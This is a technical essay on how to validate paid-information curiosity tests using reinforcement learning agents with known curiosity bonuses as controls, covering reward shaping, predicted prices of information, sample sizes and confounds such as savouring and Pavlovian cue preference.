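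The same agent's behaviour in the Disco Maze suggests a general disposition to explore. Each episode took place in a new maze, so a memorised route was useless. The agent learned to follow each branch as far as it could and then backtrack, often by a few dozen steps, to reach an unexplored one. The maze had no extrinsic reward, however, so the experiment does not show that the agent would have given up reward to explore.

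An experimenter could instead leave learning on during the test. The bonus then still acts as a reward, but the agent changes from round to round, and the most it will give up for information may differ between the start and end of the test.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Some bonuses leave the best policy exactly as it was, however large they are. They belong to a family known as potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s), called its potential, which says how desirable the state is. On moving from s to s′, the agent receives

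F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀) + γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁) + … = γᴺφ(s_N) − φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the first and last remain. The agent's actions don't affect the starting state s₀. If the final potential is also the same for every policy, the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's total, and the policy that was best without it is still best. Designers usually ensure this by setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode. In a task that never ends, the final term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits.

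The lever example shows how such a bonus could mislead an experimenter. Let the potential be 2 when the agent knows the fact and 0 when it does not, with γ = 1. The agent gains 2 when it learns the fact and loses 2 when the round ends and the potential returns to zero. The informative lever is therefore worth 9 + 2 − 2 = 9 points, and the best policy is to pull the lever worth 10. If the designer forgot to return the potential to zero, the training code would look almost the same, but the informative lever would be worth 11 and the agent would give up a point of ordinary reward to learn the fact.

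Lidayan and colleagues extend the result to potentials that depend on everything the agent has seen so far, such as the number of different levers it has tried. They prove that adding a bonus based on such a potential does not change the best learning algorithm. They also prove that any bonus without this form changes the best algorithm in at least one learning problem. A designer who wants a lasting drive must therefore avoid potential-based bonuses, but a different bonus may still make no difference in a particular test.

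For agents that learn a fixed policy, Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker result that applies to many curiosity bonuses. If the potential never falls and has an upper limit, it must eventually almost stop rising, and after that no policy can earn much from it. The policy that maximises the combined reward is then nearly the best one for the extrinsic reward alone. Lidayan and colleagues place bonuses for the total information gathered in this class, including versions of count-based reward and information gain. After enough training in an unchanging world, an agent with such a bonus will have no reason to give up extrinsic reward for more information about that world, so an experimenter who wants a positive control has to supply new things to learn.

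In one example, an agent faces a hundred levers, only one of which gives a reward. An agent whose bonus was based on a potential equal to the number of different levers tried explored more levers than an agent without a bonus, then settled on the rewarding one. A second agent earned a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls. It kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others, and so lost reward indefinitely. Its bonus depended only on variety in its own actions, so it would have switched just as much with nothing left to discover. An experimenter who saw only the lost reward might still call it the more curious of the two agents with bonuses.

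Increasing the bonus weight does not prevent the cancellation. In another experiment, a car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Depending on its size, a simple bonus for being far from the bottom could teach the agent to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the bonus. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far helped the agent find the goal, and Lidayan and colleagues note that this version preserves the best policy at any scale. These results concern policies that maximise the reward, and an agent part-way through training may still show some effect of a bonus that would eventually cancel.

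### *Never Give Up* as a graded control

Ordinary curiosity bonuses fade over training, but *Never Give Up* describes one that persists. It multiplies two measures of novelty. The first is the count-based term 1/√n, which uses a memory that is cleared at the start of each episode. The second comes from random network distillation and falls as the agent becomes familiar with the game over training, but never below 1. The agent therefore still earns a bonus when it first enters a room in a new episode, even if it has entered that room in thousands of earlier ones. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues point out that the resulting tendency to explore is built into the agent's value estimates and cannot easily be turned off.

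In one design, a single neural network learns 32 policies, each with its own bonus weight from 0 to 0.3. An extra input selects the policy, so a researcher can change the weight without changing the network. These policies are close to a ready-made set of graded controls for validating a curiosity test. The policy with weight 0 would be the negative control, and a researcher could use the others to find how strong a drive has to be before the test detects it.

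However, the weights are not evenly spread. The researchers wanted mostly strong explorers and strong point-scorers, and by their formula only seven of the 32 weights lie between 0.03 and 0.27. They also gave the policies different discount factors, from 0.997 at weight 0 to 0.99 at weight 0.3. A point 100 steps away is worth 0.74 at the first value and 0.37 at the second. The most exploratory policy would value distant points less even without a bonus, and a test could mistake this difference for curiosity. A set of controls built for curiosity tests should use one discount factor throughout.

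The researchers compared the two extreme policies on 57 Atari games. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

| Game | Bonus weight 0 | Bonus weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| *Pitfall!* | 7,800 | 1,300 |
| *Q\*Bert* | 451,900 | 449,000 |
| *Pong* | 19.6 | −9.7 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 10,400 | 16,800 |

On *Pitfall!*, a jungle game in which points are rare, the policies behave very differently. On *Q\*Bert* their scores are nearly the same, and the difference is much smaller than the variation between training runs. The researchers report that this happened in many games, and suggest that a bonus matters less when a game gives points frequently. If a curiosity test built into *Q\*Bert* gave the same result at both weights, the problem might be the controls, because two agents trained with different bonus weights may behave in much the same way.

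The exploratory policy scored more points on average in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player searches underground rooms for keys and treasure, because reaching a high score takes many steps that bring no immediate reward. Since exploring raised the score, a game like this cannot test whether an agent will give up reward for information.

A low score in *Pong* could mean that an agent failed to learn the game, even in what looks like the clearest case of giving up points for novelty. The score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, with a maximum of 21. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained an agent with a single policy and a constant weight of 0.3. It scored −9.4, against 19.6 for the 32-policy agent at weight zero. The researchers describe the single-policy agent as having failed to learn, but it may have sacrificed points for new screens. Comparing how much bonus the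 policies collected would help to settle the question, because an exploratory policy that lost points and gained novelty would have traded one for the other.

The policy with weight 0 is also an imperfect negative control, because it shares a network with 31 policies that have a bonus. Sharing helped it on *Pitfall!*, where a similar agent trained entirely without a bonus never achieved a positive score. But sharing seems to have hurt it on *Breakout*, where it scored 533 points, compared with 838 for the agent without a bonus. The researchers suspect that what the network learned from the bonus interfered. A separate agent trained without a bonus would better show how an agent behaves without curiosity.

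### Is seeking novelty the same as being curious?

An agent may have a lasting drive and still not be curious in the ordinary sense. Ady and colleagues argue in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* that intrinsic reward produces behaviour unlike curiosity, because rewarding an agent for reaching a situation encourages it to go back to it.

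*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* says that a curious agent should go where it expects to find the answer to its question, lose interest once it has the answer, and come to prefer situations that raise questions. Its curiosity should also end when something distracts it, and should build on what it already knows. Intrinsic reward seems badly suited to making an agent go where it expects to find an answer, because the agent can only receive a reward for an observation after making it, when the observation is no longer new.

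Ady and colleagues built an agent that moves around an 11-by-11 grid to show that such behaviour is possible. Whenever the agent reaches the centre, the program picks a target square near the top and gives the agent a temporary set of values that leads it straight there and disappears on arrival. A second, permanent set records the agent's learned preferences. After 5,000 steps, the agent had learned to value the centre, where questions arose, much more than the targets, where it found the answers.

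This agent would make a poor positive control as it stands. The program specifies when it should be curious and where the answer is, so the agent does not detect for itself that it lacks information. The grid also contains no extrinsic reward, so the agent has no reward to give up for the answer.

The best reply to the objection is that it applies only to bonuses attached to places, and a designer can reward changes in the agent's knowledge instead. Ady and colleagues distinguish the state of the environment from the state of an agent's knowledge. An agent can return to the same room many times, but once it learns who committed a murder, it does not normally go back to not knowing. Suppose the designer gives the agent a memory and rewards it for reducing its uncertainty about a hidden outcome. The agent earns the bonus only the first time it sees the answer, so its interest ends once it knows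 the answer. Because a reinforcement learning agent also values actions that lead to later reward, it can learn to go from the place where a question arises to the place where the answer is. It may even learn to seek out places where questions arise, because it can earn the bonus only after visiting them.

*Five Properties* acknowledges that many intrinsic rewards decay with repeated visits, and it describes agents that plan routes to observations they expect to be new. It also says that specific curiosity and intrinsic reward seem to serve different purposes. Intrinsic reward usually helps an agent cover its surroundings, whereas a curious person can ignore almost everything to answer one question.

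The reply does not cover everything on the list, because an information-gain bonus gives no obvious reason for curiosity to end when the agent is distracted, or to favour subjects the agent already knows about. A paid-information test does not measure those properties, though. An agent that seeks answers and then loses interest in them has the features that such a test requires, unlike an agent drawn to novel pictures, which may sometimes pay for the same option.

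### Checking an agent before using it as a control

Using the paid-information test itself to decide which agents are curious would be circular. If the experimenter drops every agent that fails because it supposedly wasn't curious, the test will appear to have perfect sensitivity however bad it is. The evidence for the drive has to come from another source, and the experimenter should decide which agents qualify before running the test.

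The experimenter can gather some of that evidence without observing any behaviour, by running the test's own screens through the bonus formula with the agent's visit counts, models and beliefs as they stand when the test begins. The informative option should earn a larger bonus than the uninformative one, and the difference should vanish when the outcome is already certain. This check would show whether the bonus has faded, whether it rewards flickering pictures, and whether it rewards learning a lottery's odds when the test offers only the result. The experimenter should then add up the bonus over a complete round, including the final step, to check that the bonuses from different steps don't cancel out.

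The agent also has to show the drive in a separate task, with its weights frozen if they will be frozen in the test. The agent should not have to give up any reward to get the information, and the place or colour that provides it should change, so that a habit of choosing one place or colour cannot be mistaken for the drive. The Disco Maze similarly generates a new maze for every episode, and Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka swapped the meanings of the colours in their experiment with monkeys.

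The negative controls should have the same design, discount factor and amount of training as the agents with a bonus, but separate networks. Each kind of agent needs several training runs, because chance differences between runs can be large. At weight 0, the three runs on *Pitfall!* had an average score of 7,800 with a reported uncertainty of 4,000. Both kinds of agent should also choose the larger reward when there is no information to gain. An agent that cannot do this may be incompetent, like the one that lost at *Pong*, and its low score in the test would not be evidence of what it was seeking.

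Finally, the experimenter should spread the bonus weights across the range in which behaviour changes, using a few trial runs in the separate task to find that range. If agents with larger weights seek more information there, the weight is a reasonable measure of the strength of the drive. If behaviour stays the same from one weight to the next, as it nearly did on *Q\*Bert*, the experimenter should count those agents as one control when calculating sensitivity.

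## How known curious agents should behave in paid-information tasks

If a test misses a curious agent, an experimenter can fault the test only after working out what the agent should have done. For simple tasks this takes a few lines of arithmetic. The maximum prices below are calculated from the bonus formulas, and nobody appears to have measured them in trained agents. The calculations assume that the agent has learned the task, knows the odds, maximises its expected discounted reward exactly and still counts its bonus as reward during the test, and that it pays at the moment of choice. The bonus weight η is in points per bit, so an agent with η = 0.3 treats one bit as worth 0.3 points.

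### The early-cue task

Suppose a lottery pays 1 point or nothing with equal probability, and the agent sees the result 10 steps after choosing. The informative option immediately shows a cue that reveals the result. The uninformative option shows the same blank cue every time. The discount factor is 0.99.

A prediction-error agent earns the surprise of each observation, −log₂ p. If it buys the information, it earns 1 bit at the cue and nothing at the result, which it can now predict. If it declines, it earns nothing at the blank cue and 1 bit at the result, and ten steps of discounting reduce that bit to 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904. With E for the discounted value of the prize and c for the price, the options are worth

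informative: E + η − c

uninformative: E + 0.904η

The agent buys the information if c is below 0.096η. At η = 0.3, it will give up at most 0.029 points, about 6% of the average prize of 0.5 points.

The price is low because the agent gets its bit of surprise either way, and buying only brings it forward. An agent that does not discount (γ = 1) would pay nothing. A longer wait raises the maximum price, to 0.634η when the result comes after 100 steps. The discount factor matters just as much. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues used values from 0.99 to 0.997. With the same bonus weight and a 10-step wait, an agent at 0.99 would pay more than three times as much as one at 0.997. The timing of the payment has a smaller effect. If the experimenter deducts the price from the prize ten steps later, the maximum rises to 0.106η.

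An agent rewarded for information gain about the hidden outcome has the same maximum price of 0.096η, because it also learns one bit either now or later. Viteri and colleagues prove a similar result for their machine with the alarm, where an agent that maximises information gain inspects the machine at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Without discounting, the agent eventually gains the same two bits on average under every policy, so it has no reason to prefer inspection.

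A designer can make advance information worth far more by penalising the agent for every step it spends uncertain. If each step costs η per bit of uncertainty, ten steps cost

η(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹) ≈ 9.56η

and the agent would pay up to that amount to avoid them. This is exactly 100 times the price for a one-off bonus with the same weight. Two agents with "η = 0.3" in their code can therefore differ a hundredfold in what they will pay, so an experimenter should compare agents by predicted price and not by weight.

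The model that best fits the choices of Bennett and colleagues' participants applies a continuing penalty for uncertainty. At each step, it multiplies the value of future rewards by e^(−kH), where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits and k is the person's aversion to it. With k = 0.01, ten steps at 1 bit reduce the value of the prize by 9.5%, so the agent would pay up to 9.5% of the prize to learn the outcome immediately. Doubling the prize would double that amount, which does not happen with a bonus that adds η per bit. At k = 0, the model describes someone who cares only about money and so is indifferent to free information and won't pay for information, as should be true of an agent with a bonus weight of zero.

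Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016), in *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, came close to running such controls. They built simulated agents to explain how two monkeys searched for cues. In each round, a first cue indicated a 0%, 50% or 100% chance of reward. A second cue, hidden behind one of three white squares, showed whether the reward would come. Uncovering a square did not affect the reward and carried a penalty of 0.1, a tenth of the reward. Agents rewarded only by the task rarely searched, whatever the first cue. Agents that also had an information reward, which penalised uncertainty in each state, searched often after a 50% cue and equally little after the other two, when the outcome was already certain. A working test should reproduce this peak at 50% for any agent whose curiosity bonus concerns the hidden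 outcome.

### When the uninformative option is random

In most early-cue experiments, the uninformative cue varies at random so that it looks like the informative one. This reverses the behavior we would predict from a prediction-error agent if the cue were blank.

Suppose the uninformative option shows one of two pictures with equal probability. The agent earns 1 bit because it cannot predict the picture, and another 0.904 bits, after discounting, because it cannot predict the result. The informative option still earns only 1 bit. The agent should therefore refuse the information even when it is free, and give up as much as 0.904η to avoid it.

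The cards that Bennett and colleagues used have this property. Each card was equally likely to be red or black in either set, so five cards carry five bits of surprise whichever set the agent chooses. The result adds a sixth bit after the uninformative set but none after the informative set, so a prediction-error agent would turn down free information that most people accept. An experimenter might conclude that the agent was incurious or disliked information, even though its bonus strongly affected every choice.

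An agent rewarded for information gain about the hidden outcome gets no reward from a random picture, so the most it will pay stays at 0.096η. It is the better positive control for the usual form of the task.

The task that Daddaoua and colleagues designed would separate the two agents even more clearly. They arranged the pictures so that every first cue had two equally likely pictures as its possible second cue, including when the first cue had already settled the outcome. After a 100% cue, the second cue is therefore a 1-bit surprise to a prediction-error agent, and an agent that does not look misses it. After a 50% cue the second cue is also a 1-bit surprise, but looking makes the later result predictable and so removes a bit that the agent would have earned anyway. A prediction-error agent should search more after the 100% cue than after the 50% cue, the opposite of an agent that wants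 to know the outcome. (The agent also earns surprise from finding out where the cue is, but equally so in every case.)

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives formulas that show why a test needs some randomness to tell surprise-seeking agents from knowledge-seeking ones. An observation can be improbable because the agent does not know which of several possible worlds it is in, or because the world itself is noisy. Without noise, only ignorance can make an observation improbable, so the two kinds of agent behave alike. With noise, they behave differently, as in the noisy television example, because only the surprise-seeking agent is drawn to the noise.

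### Agents that stop buying

An agent rewarded for learning how the world works has little to gain from a paid-information test. At first it may not know which cue means a win, but this is only 1 bit of uncertainty about a fixed rule, and the agent resolves it by buying one cue and seeing the result. After that, each cue reveals only the outcome of one lottery, so the agent is indifferent to free information and won't pay for it. In experiments by Aslanides and colleagues, an information-gain agent with nothing left to learn acted at random. In a paid-information test, such an agent would choose the informative option about 50% of the time when it is free, the same as an agent with no curiosity bonus.

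In the simulation in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026), a single agent's curiosity shifted from the world's rules to a hidden outcome. On each trial the agent could probe a gate whose workings it did not know, or visit a cue that revealed the trial's hidden reward condition. It probed the gate at first, then switched to the cue as the error in its beliefs about the gate fell from 0.83 to 0.18. The cue provided new information on every trial. A version that already knew how the gate worked went to the cue on the first trial. An experimenter who wants a lasting positive control should therefore reward the agent for gaining information about the outcome.

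A count-based agent also stops buying. Suppose η = 0.3, each purchase costs 0.1 points, and only the informative option's screen earns a bonus. The nth purchase then earns a bonus of 0.3/√n points. The eighth bonus is 0.106, slightly more than the purchase costs, and the ninth is exactly 0.1. The agent buys eight times in a row, is indifferent at the ninth opportunity and then stops. Over 200 trials, it buys information about 4% of the time. An experimenter who looked only at that total would call the agent incurious, even though it bought on every one of the first eight trials.

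The pattern is harder to recognise if the uninformative option earns a bonus too. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a standard bonus based on how often the agent has taken each action in each state, so the uninformative option also earns a bonus at first. Suppose the agent compares only the immediate rewards and includes the current choice in its count. It starts with the uninformative option, because both options are equally new and that one is free. It first buys information on the third trial, once the free option has become more familiar, and then on roughly the 9th, 19th, 40th, 82nd and 184th. Six purchases in 200 trials, at widening intervals, look very much like occasional carelessness.

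### The counterfactual task

In the counterfactual task, the subject can pay to see the result of a gamble it has already turned down. If the agent declines, it never sees the result. A prediction-error agent can't get that surprise later, so it will pay up to its full bonus weight, η, for each bit. A rejected gamble with even odds carries one bit, so the maximum price is η, more than ten times the price in the 10-step early-cue task. An agent rewarded for information gain has the same maximum, provided its formula includes beliefs about the rejected gamble. If the designer included only beliefs about the agent's own upcoming reward, the agent will pay nothing, and a negative result will be correct.

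This calculation is easy to do for the balloon game. In *The Lure of Counterfactual Curiosity*, FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama (2021) drew each balloon's limit at random from the whole numbers 0 to 12, and participants chose in advance how many times to pump. In one experiment, participants could pay 5 points to see the limit afterwards. If five pumps do not burst the balloon, the limit must be one of the eight numbers from 5 to 12, so seeing it gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. After nine successful pumps only four limits are possible, so seeing the limit gives 2 bits, and after twelve it gives 0 bits because the limit must be 12.

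An agent with η = 2 points per bit would therefore pay up to 6 points after five successful pumps and up to 4 after nine. At a price of 5 points, it should buy after seven successful pumps or fewer and decline after eight or more. Lau and colleagues found no such relationship in people playing a similar game, but an agent built this way has to show it. If an analysis cannot detect the relationship in the agent's choices, it isn't sensitive enough to test for it in other players.

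The price of information in this game is also low enough for the test to detect a weak curiosity drive. Each pump was worth between 1 and 100 points, so five successful pumps earned about 250 points on average. An agent would pay 5 points for 3 bits if η were above 1.67 points per bit, and 1.67 points is less than 1% of that average win.

### Unequal odds and larger amounts of information

A gamble with a 90% chance of winning carries 0.469 bits of information, and the predicted prices shrink in proportion. The maximum price falls from 0.096η to 0.045η in the early-cue task with a blank alternative, and from η to 0.469η in the counterfactual task.

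The table gives maximum prices for the even-odds gamble as multiples of η, with those for the 90/10 gamble in brackets. A negative number means the agent will give up that much to avoid the information. The random alternative shows one of two pictures with the same odds as the gamble. For the agent with a continuing penalty, the counterfactual figures assume its uncertainty would otherwise last ten steps.

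| Agent | Early cue, blank alternative | Early cue, random alternative | Counterfactual, blank alternative | Counterfactual, random alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus weight zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction error | 0.096 (0.045) | −0.904 (−0.424) | 1 (0.469) | 0 (0) |
| Information gain about the hidden outcome | 0.096 (0.045) | 0.096 (0.045) | 1 (0.469) | 1 (0.469) |
| Penalty for each uncertain step | 9.56 (4.48) | 9.56 (4.48) | 9.56 (4.48) | 9.56 (4.48) |
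| Information gain about how the world works, or learning progress | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Count-based or random network distillation, familiar screens | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 |

These figures depend on measuring surprise in bits. For many prediction-error agents, the bonus is a squared error instead. If such an agent forecasts the size of the prize, its average bonus is the variance of the prize. Going from even odds to 90/10 reduces the variance to 36% of its original value, but reduces the entropy to 47%. An experimenter should calculate the expected curve from the agent's own bonus.

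Some agents will pay more for less information. Viteri and colleagues compare one option that reveals four coin tosses at once with another that reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Two of the rewards they study depend on how far each observation moves the agent's beliefs, and both are higher for the three tosses at every discount factor from 0.9 upwards. The simpler one adds up the sizes of the changes in probability across all possibilities. Learning four tosses at once takes one of 16 equally likely possibilities from 1/16 to 1 and the other 15 from 1/16 to 0, a total change of 1.875. Learning a single toss halves the number of possibilities, a total change of 1, so three tosses learned separately give 3 before discounting. A reward for the fall in entropy is higher for the four tosses. A test that requires every curious agent to pay more for more bits would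 wrongly fail an agent rewarded for changes in its beliefs, though such an agent is arguably a poor model of curiosity.

### A protocol for the controls

The predictions suggest that the main positive control in a validation study should be an agent rewarded for information gain about the hidden outcome, because it is the only agent whose bonus is one-off and applies in all four versions of the task. The study should test this agent at several bonus weights, alongside a matched agent with a weight of zero. Prediction-error and count-based agents are also worth including because the test ought to distinguish them from the main control.

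The experimenter should then choose prices that fall between the predicted maximum prices. For a 1-point prize at even odds and the same discount factor of 0.99, the predictions for the information-gain agent are:

| Bonus weight | Early cue, 10 steps | Early cue, 100 steps | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.029 | 0.190 | 0.3 |

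Prices of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.15 and 0.4 points suit both the 100-step task and the counterfactual task. The agent with the smallest positive weight should buy at prices up to 0.01, the next at prices up to 0.04 and the strongest at prices up to 0.15, and none should pay 0.4. In the 10-step task these prices would be nearly useless, because the two weaker agents would take the information only when it was free.

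Prices from a human experiment can be unsuitable in the same way. The lowest price Bennett and colleagues charged was 1 cent, payable only after a win, so it averaged half a cent. In a 10-step task with that price, an information-gain agent would pay only if it valued one bit of information at more than 4.7 cents.

Some trials should offer a choice between random pictures and a blank screen, neither of which gives information about the prize. A prediction-error agent will give up as much as η in reward to see random pictures with one bit of entropy, while the information-gain agent will give up nothing. Other trials should offer the informative cue when the outcome is already certain, as Daddaoua and colleagues did with their 0% and 100% cues.

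The experimenter should also vary which part of the task is new. After the agent has seen the usual screens many times, the informative cue could appear against an unfamiliar background. This should make a count-based agent willing to pay again for a few trials, without changing how much the information-gain agent pays. Swapping which picture means a win creates a new rule to learn, so it should briefly make an agent rewarded for learning how the world works willing to pay again. A fresh lottery behind familiar screens is enough to give the main control a reason to pay, but not the count-based agent or the agent rewarded for learning how the world works.

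Buying must not take longer than declining, because an agent that discounts the future loses value by waiting. FitzGibbon and colleagues displayed the balloon's limit for four seconds and made people who declined wait four seconds as well. Suppose an agent expects an endless series of rounds, ten steps apart, with an average prize of half a point. At γ = 0.99, the series is worth about 4.7 points. If looking at the information delays everything after it by four steps, the series loses 3.9% of its value, or 0.19 points. This loss is more than six times what an agent with η = 0.3 would give up for information in the 10-step task.

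### How many choices and how many agents

Real agents do not switch cleanly from buying to declining at their maximum price, so the experimenter needs enough choices to distinguish a preference from chance. The usual calculation for a proportion, for which NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, derives a formula, uses the normal approximation:

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

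Here p₀ is the rate expected by chance and p₁ is the rate the experimenter hopes to detect. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, which means the experimenter would detect a true rate of p₁ four times out of five. The experimenter needs about 194 choices to distinguish an agent that takes free information 60% of the time from one that takes it 50% of the time. Detecting a rate of 70% takes 47 choices, and detecting 55% takes 783. If the experimenter compares the agent with its zero-weight partner instead of assuming that the partner chooses at exactly 50%, detecting a difference between 60% and 50% takes about 388 choices from each.

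The experimenter can tell which of these cases applies from the predicted prices. Daddaoua and colleagues let their simulated agents choose with some randomness, and their default setting corresponds to β = 5 in the logistic curve described earlier. At that setting, an information-gain agent with η = 0.3 in the 10-step early-cue task would choose free information 53.6% of the time, so detecting the preference would take about 1,530 choices. Lengthening the wait to 100 steps raises the rate to 72% and reduces the number of choices needed to 38. Designing the task around the predicted price can therefore take far less effort than running extra trials, although an agent may take longer to learn a task with a longer wait.

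Estimating the test's sensitivity, the share of curious agents it detects, requires many separately trained networks, because hundreds of choices by one agent provide information mainly about that agent. Suppose the test detects 20 curious agents out of 20. If its true miss rate were 14%, it would still have about a 5% chance of detecting all 20, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05, so the result doesn't rule out a miss rate of nearly 14%. To bring that upper limit below 5%, the test would have to detect 59 out of 59. The same numbers apply to specificity. A test that clears 20 zero-weight agents out of 20 could still wrongly flag almost one incurious agent in seven.

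### Reading a failed control

If a test detects no curiosity in an agent with a curiosity bonus, the experimenter should check the price first. An agent with a bonus weight of η = 0.3 that refuses to pay 0.05 points in the 10-step task is behaving as predicted, since the most it should pay is 0.029. At a price of 0.05, the task can detect only agents with a weight above about 0.52. The experimenter should report this detection limit alongside the test's sensitivity. A language model with a drive below the limit would also go undetected.

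If the price was low enough, the experimenter should next examine the record of the bonus each option earned during the test. A count-based agent whose bonus had faded is no longer a positive control for familiar screens. A prediction-error agent that chose random cards over free information earned more bonus that way, and counts as a miss only if the test claims to detect surprise-seeking. The experimenter also has to confirm that the agent reliably chose the larger reward when neither option was informative, and that it made enough choices for its predicted preference to show.

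Suppose an agent passes all these checks. The informative option earns it more bonus than it costs, and the agent buys it at about the predicted rate. If the analysis still detects no curiosity, the analysis is at fault, perhaps because it averages over too many trials or assumes the wrong relationship between price and information. If the agent does not buy at the predicted rate, its training may be the problem, and the result is weak evidence about the test until the experimenter finds out why.

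A zero-weight agent that tests as curious needs a similar investigation. It may have been choosing carelessly, in which case it will also pay for random pictures and for answers it already has. If it pays only when the outcome is uncertain, the information may have had a use that the experimenter overlooked, such as shortening the wait or helping the agent learn the odds. If the experimenter removes that use and repeats the test, the purchases should stop. If they continue, the test has a specificity problem, and it will have the same problem with a language model, where no one can set the weight to zero and check.

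## Agents that pay for information without a curiosity bonus

Positive controls measure only a test's sensitivity, so an experimenter who has run nothing else doesn't know how often incurious subjects pass. The easiest incurious subject to classify correctly is an agent trained on the task with a bonus weight of zero, because it has learned not to buy information, which loses points and brings nothing in return. Other agents without a curiosity bonus do buy information, for several reasons.

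### What a pass is worth

In the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.8 and one curious subject in ten, only a third of the subjects who passed were curious. Bayes' rule shows what that figure depends on:

P(curious | pass) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3

Reducing the share of incurious subjects who pass, currently 0.2, helps far more than raising the test's sensitivity above 0.9. Perfect sensitivity would raise the probability that a subject who passes is curious only from 33% to 36%, while a specificity of 0.99 would raise it to 91%.

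Repeating the test helps if incurious subjects pass by chance. Each pass multiplies the odds of curiosity by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so two passes would take the odds from 1:9 to 2.25:1, a probability of 69%, if their errors are independent. But a subject that passes because it enjoys looking forward to prizes will probably pass every time. If all false passes happen for this reason, the probability stays at about a third after repeated passes, and the experimenter has to change the task instead.

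### Looking forward to a prize

People enjoy looking forward to a holiday, and economists call the value of that pleasure anticipatory utility. Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, built a reinforcement learning model on this idea in which information has no value of its own. While the agent waits for a reward R due at time T, it savours the prospect, and the pleasure grows as the reward gets closer:

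a(t) = R e^(−ν(T − t))

Here ν sets how steeply the pleasure grows. The agent adds it up over the wait, discounting later moments, and multiplies the total by a weight:

w = w₀ + c|δ|

The prediction error, δ, is the change in expected reward when a cue appears, and c sets how much a surprise intensifies the anticipation that follows.

Suppose a lottery pays 1 point or nothing with equal probability, and savouring a guaranteed point over the whole wait is worth A before weighting. (For simplicity, δ here counts only the prize, not the pleasure of anticipating it.) After an uninformative cue, the agent still expects half a point, so δ is zero and its anticipation is worth 0.5w₀A. The informative option gives a good cue half the time. This cue raises the expected prize from 0.5 to 1, so δ is 0.5 and the agent savours a whole point with a weight of w₀ + 0.5c. After a bad cue, it has nothing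 to savour. On average, its anticipation is worth 0.5(w₀ + 0.5c)A, which is 0.25cA more than with the uninformative option.

With c = 0.4 and A = 1, the agent would give up as much as 0.1 points to know early. An information-gain agent with a bonus weight of 1 would give up almost the same amount, 0.096 points, in the 10-step early-cue task. An experimenter who saw only their choices in that task could not distinguish them.

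The model reproduces the behaviour of pigeons that came to prefer a signalled 50% chance of food to certain food as the wait grew longer. Iigaya and colleagues also tested it on 14 men, who could find out immediately whether they would later see an erotic picture. The men were indifferent when the wait was 2.5 or 7.5 seconds but preferred to know when it was 20 or 40 seconds. A second experiment with 31 people gave a similar pattern. The information was free in both human experiments, so they show a preference for information but not a willingness to give something up for it.

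A very long delay is better than no delay for telling a savouring agent from an information-gain agent. With no delay, there is nothing to savour and both options in an early-cue task reveal the result immediately, so neither agent has a reason to give up anything for the early cue. As the delay grows, the most the savouring agent will give up eventually falls, because it discounts the distant reward and most of the pleasure of anticipating it, while the most the information-gain agent will give up keeps rising towards its bonus weight. Offering the result of a gamble the agent has rejected also separates them, because that result gives the savouring agent nothing to look forward to. If the possible outcomes are losses, early news brings dread, so the savouring agent should prefer not to know.

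Embrey, Liew and colleagues (2020), in *Do you want to know a secret?*, tested how long delays and bad news affect people's interest in information, which was again free. In their first experiment, 40 students chose to learn the outcome immediately 63% of the time, with no detectable difference between winning and losing points. The second experiment used chocolate for one group and ten seconds of microphone feedback for another. In both groups, the preference for knowing rose from about half at a one-second delay to more than 70% at 80 seconds. People did not avoid bad news, and their interest did not fall at the longest delay, although Embrey and colleagues note that a decline might appear only with delays of minutes.

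Anticipation may still be part of what people want. In *Curiosity or savouring?* by van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues (2021), people were more curious about lotteries for gains than about lotteries for losses, but their curiosity increased with uncertainty in both. The two effects were largely independent, which suggests two separate motives. Brain recordings have not shown which mechanism is at work. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* reports results that fit both an explicit value for information and boosted anticipation.

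### Reward cues and lapses of attention

Other explanations rely on Pavlovian responses, which are automatic reactions to signals of reward or punishment. In the simplest, an animal values the cue that precedes food. If it largely ignores the cue for no food, it will choose the informative option just to see the food cue.

Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, offered pigeons two options. The first led half the time to a signal that food was certain, and otherwise to a blackout and no food. The second always led to a signal that meant a 50% chance of food. The pigeons strongly preferred the first option, even when its good signal appeared only 25% and then 12.5% of the time. At 12.5%, they were giving up three quarters of the food, and the information they got had fallen from 1 bit to 0.54. An agent that compares only the best cue each option can produce,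 ignoring how often it appears, would make the same choices.

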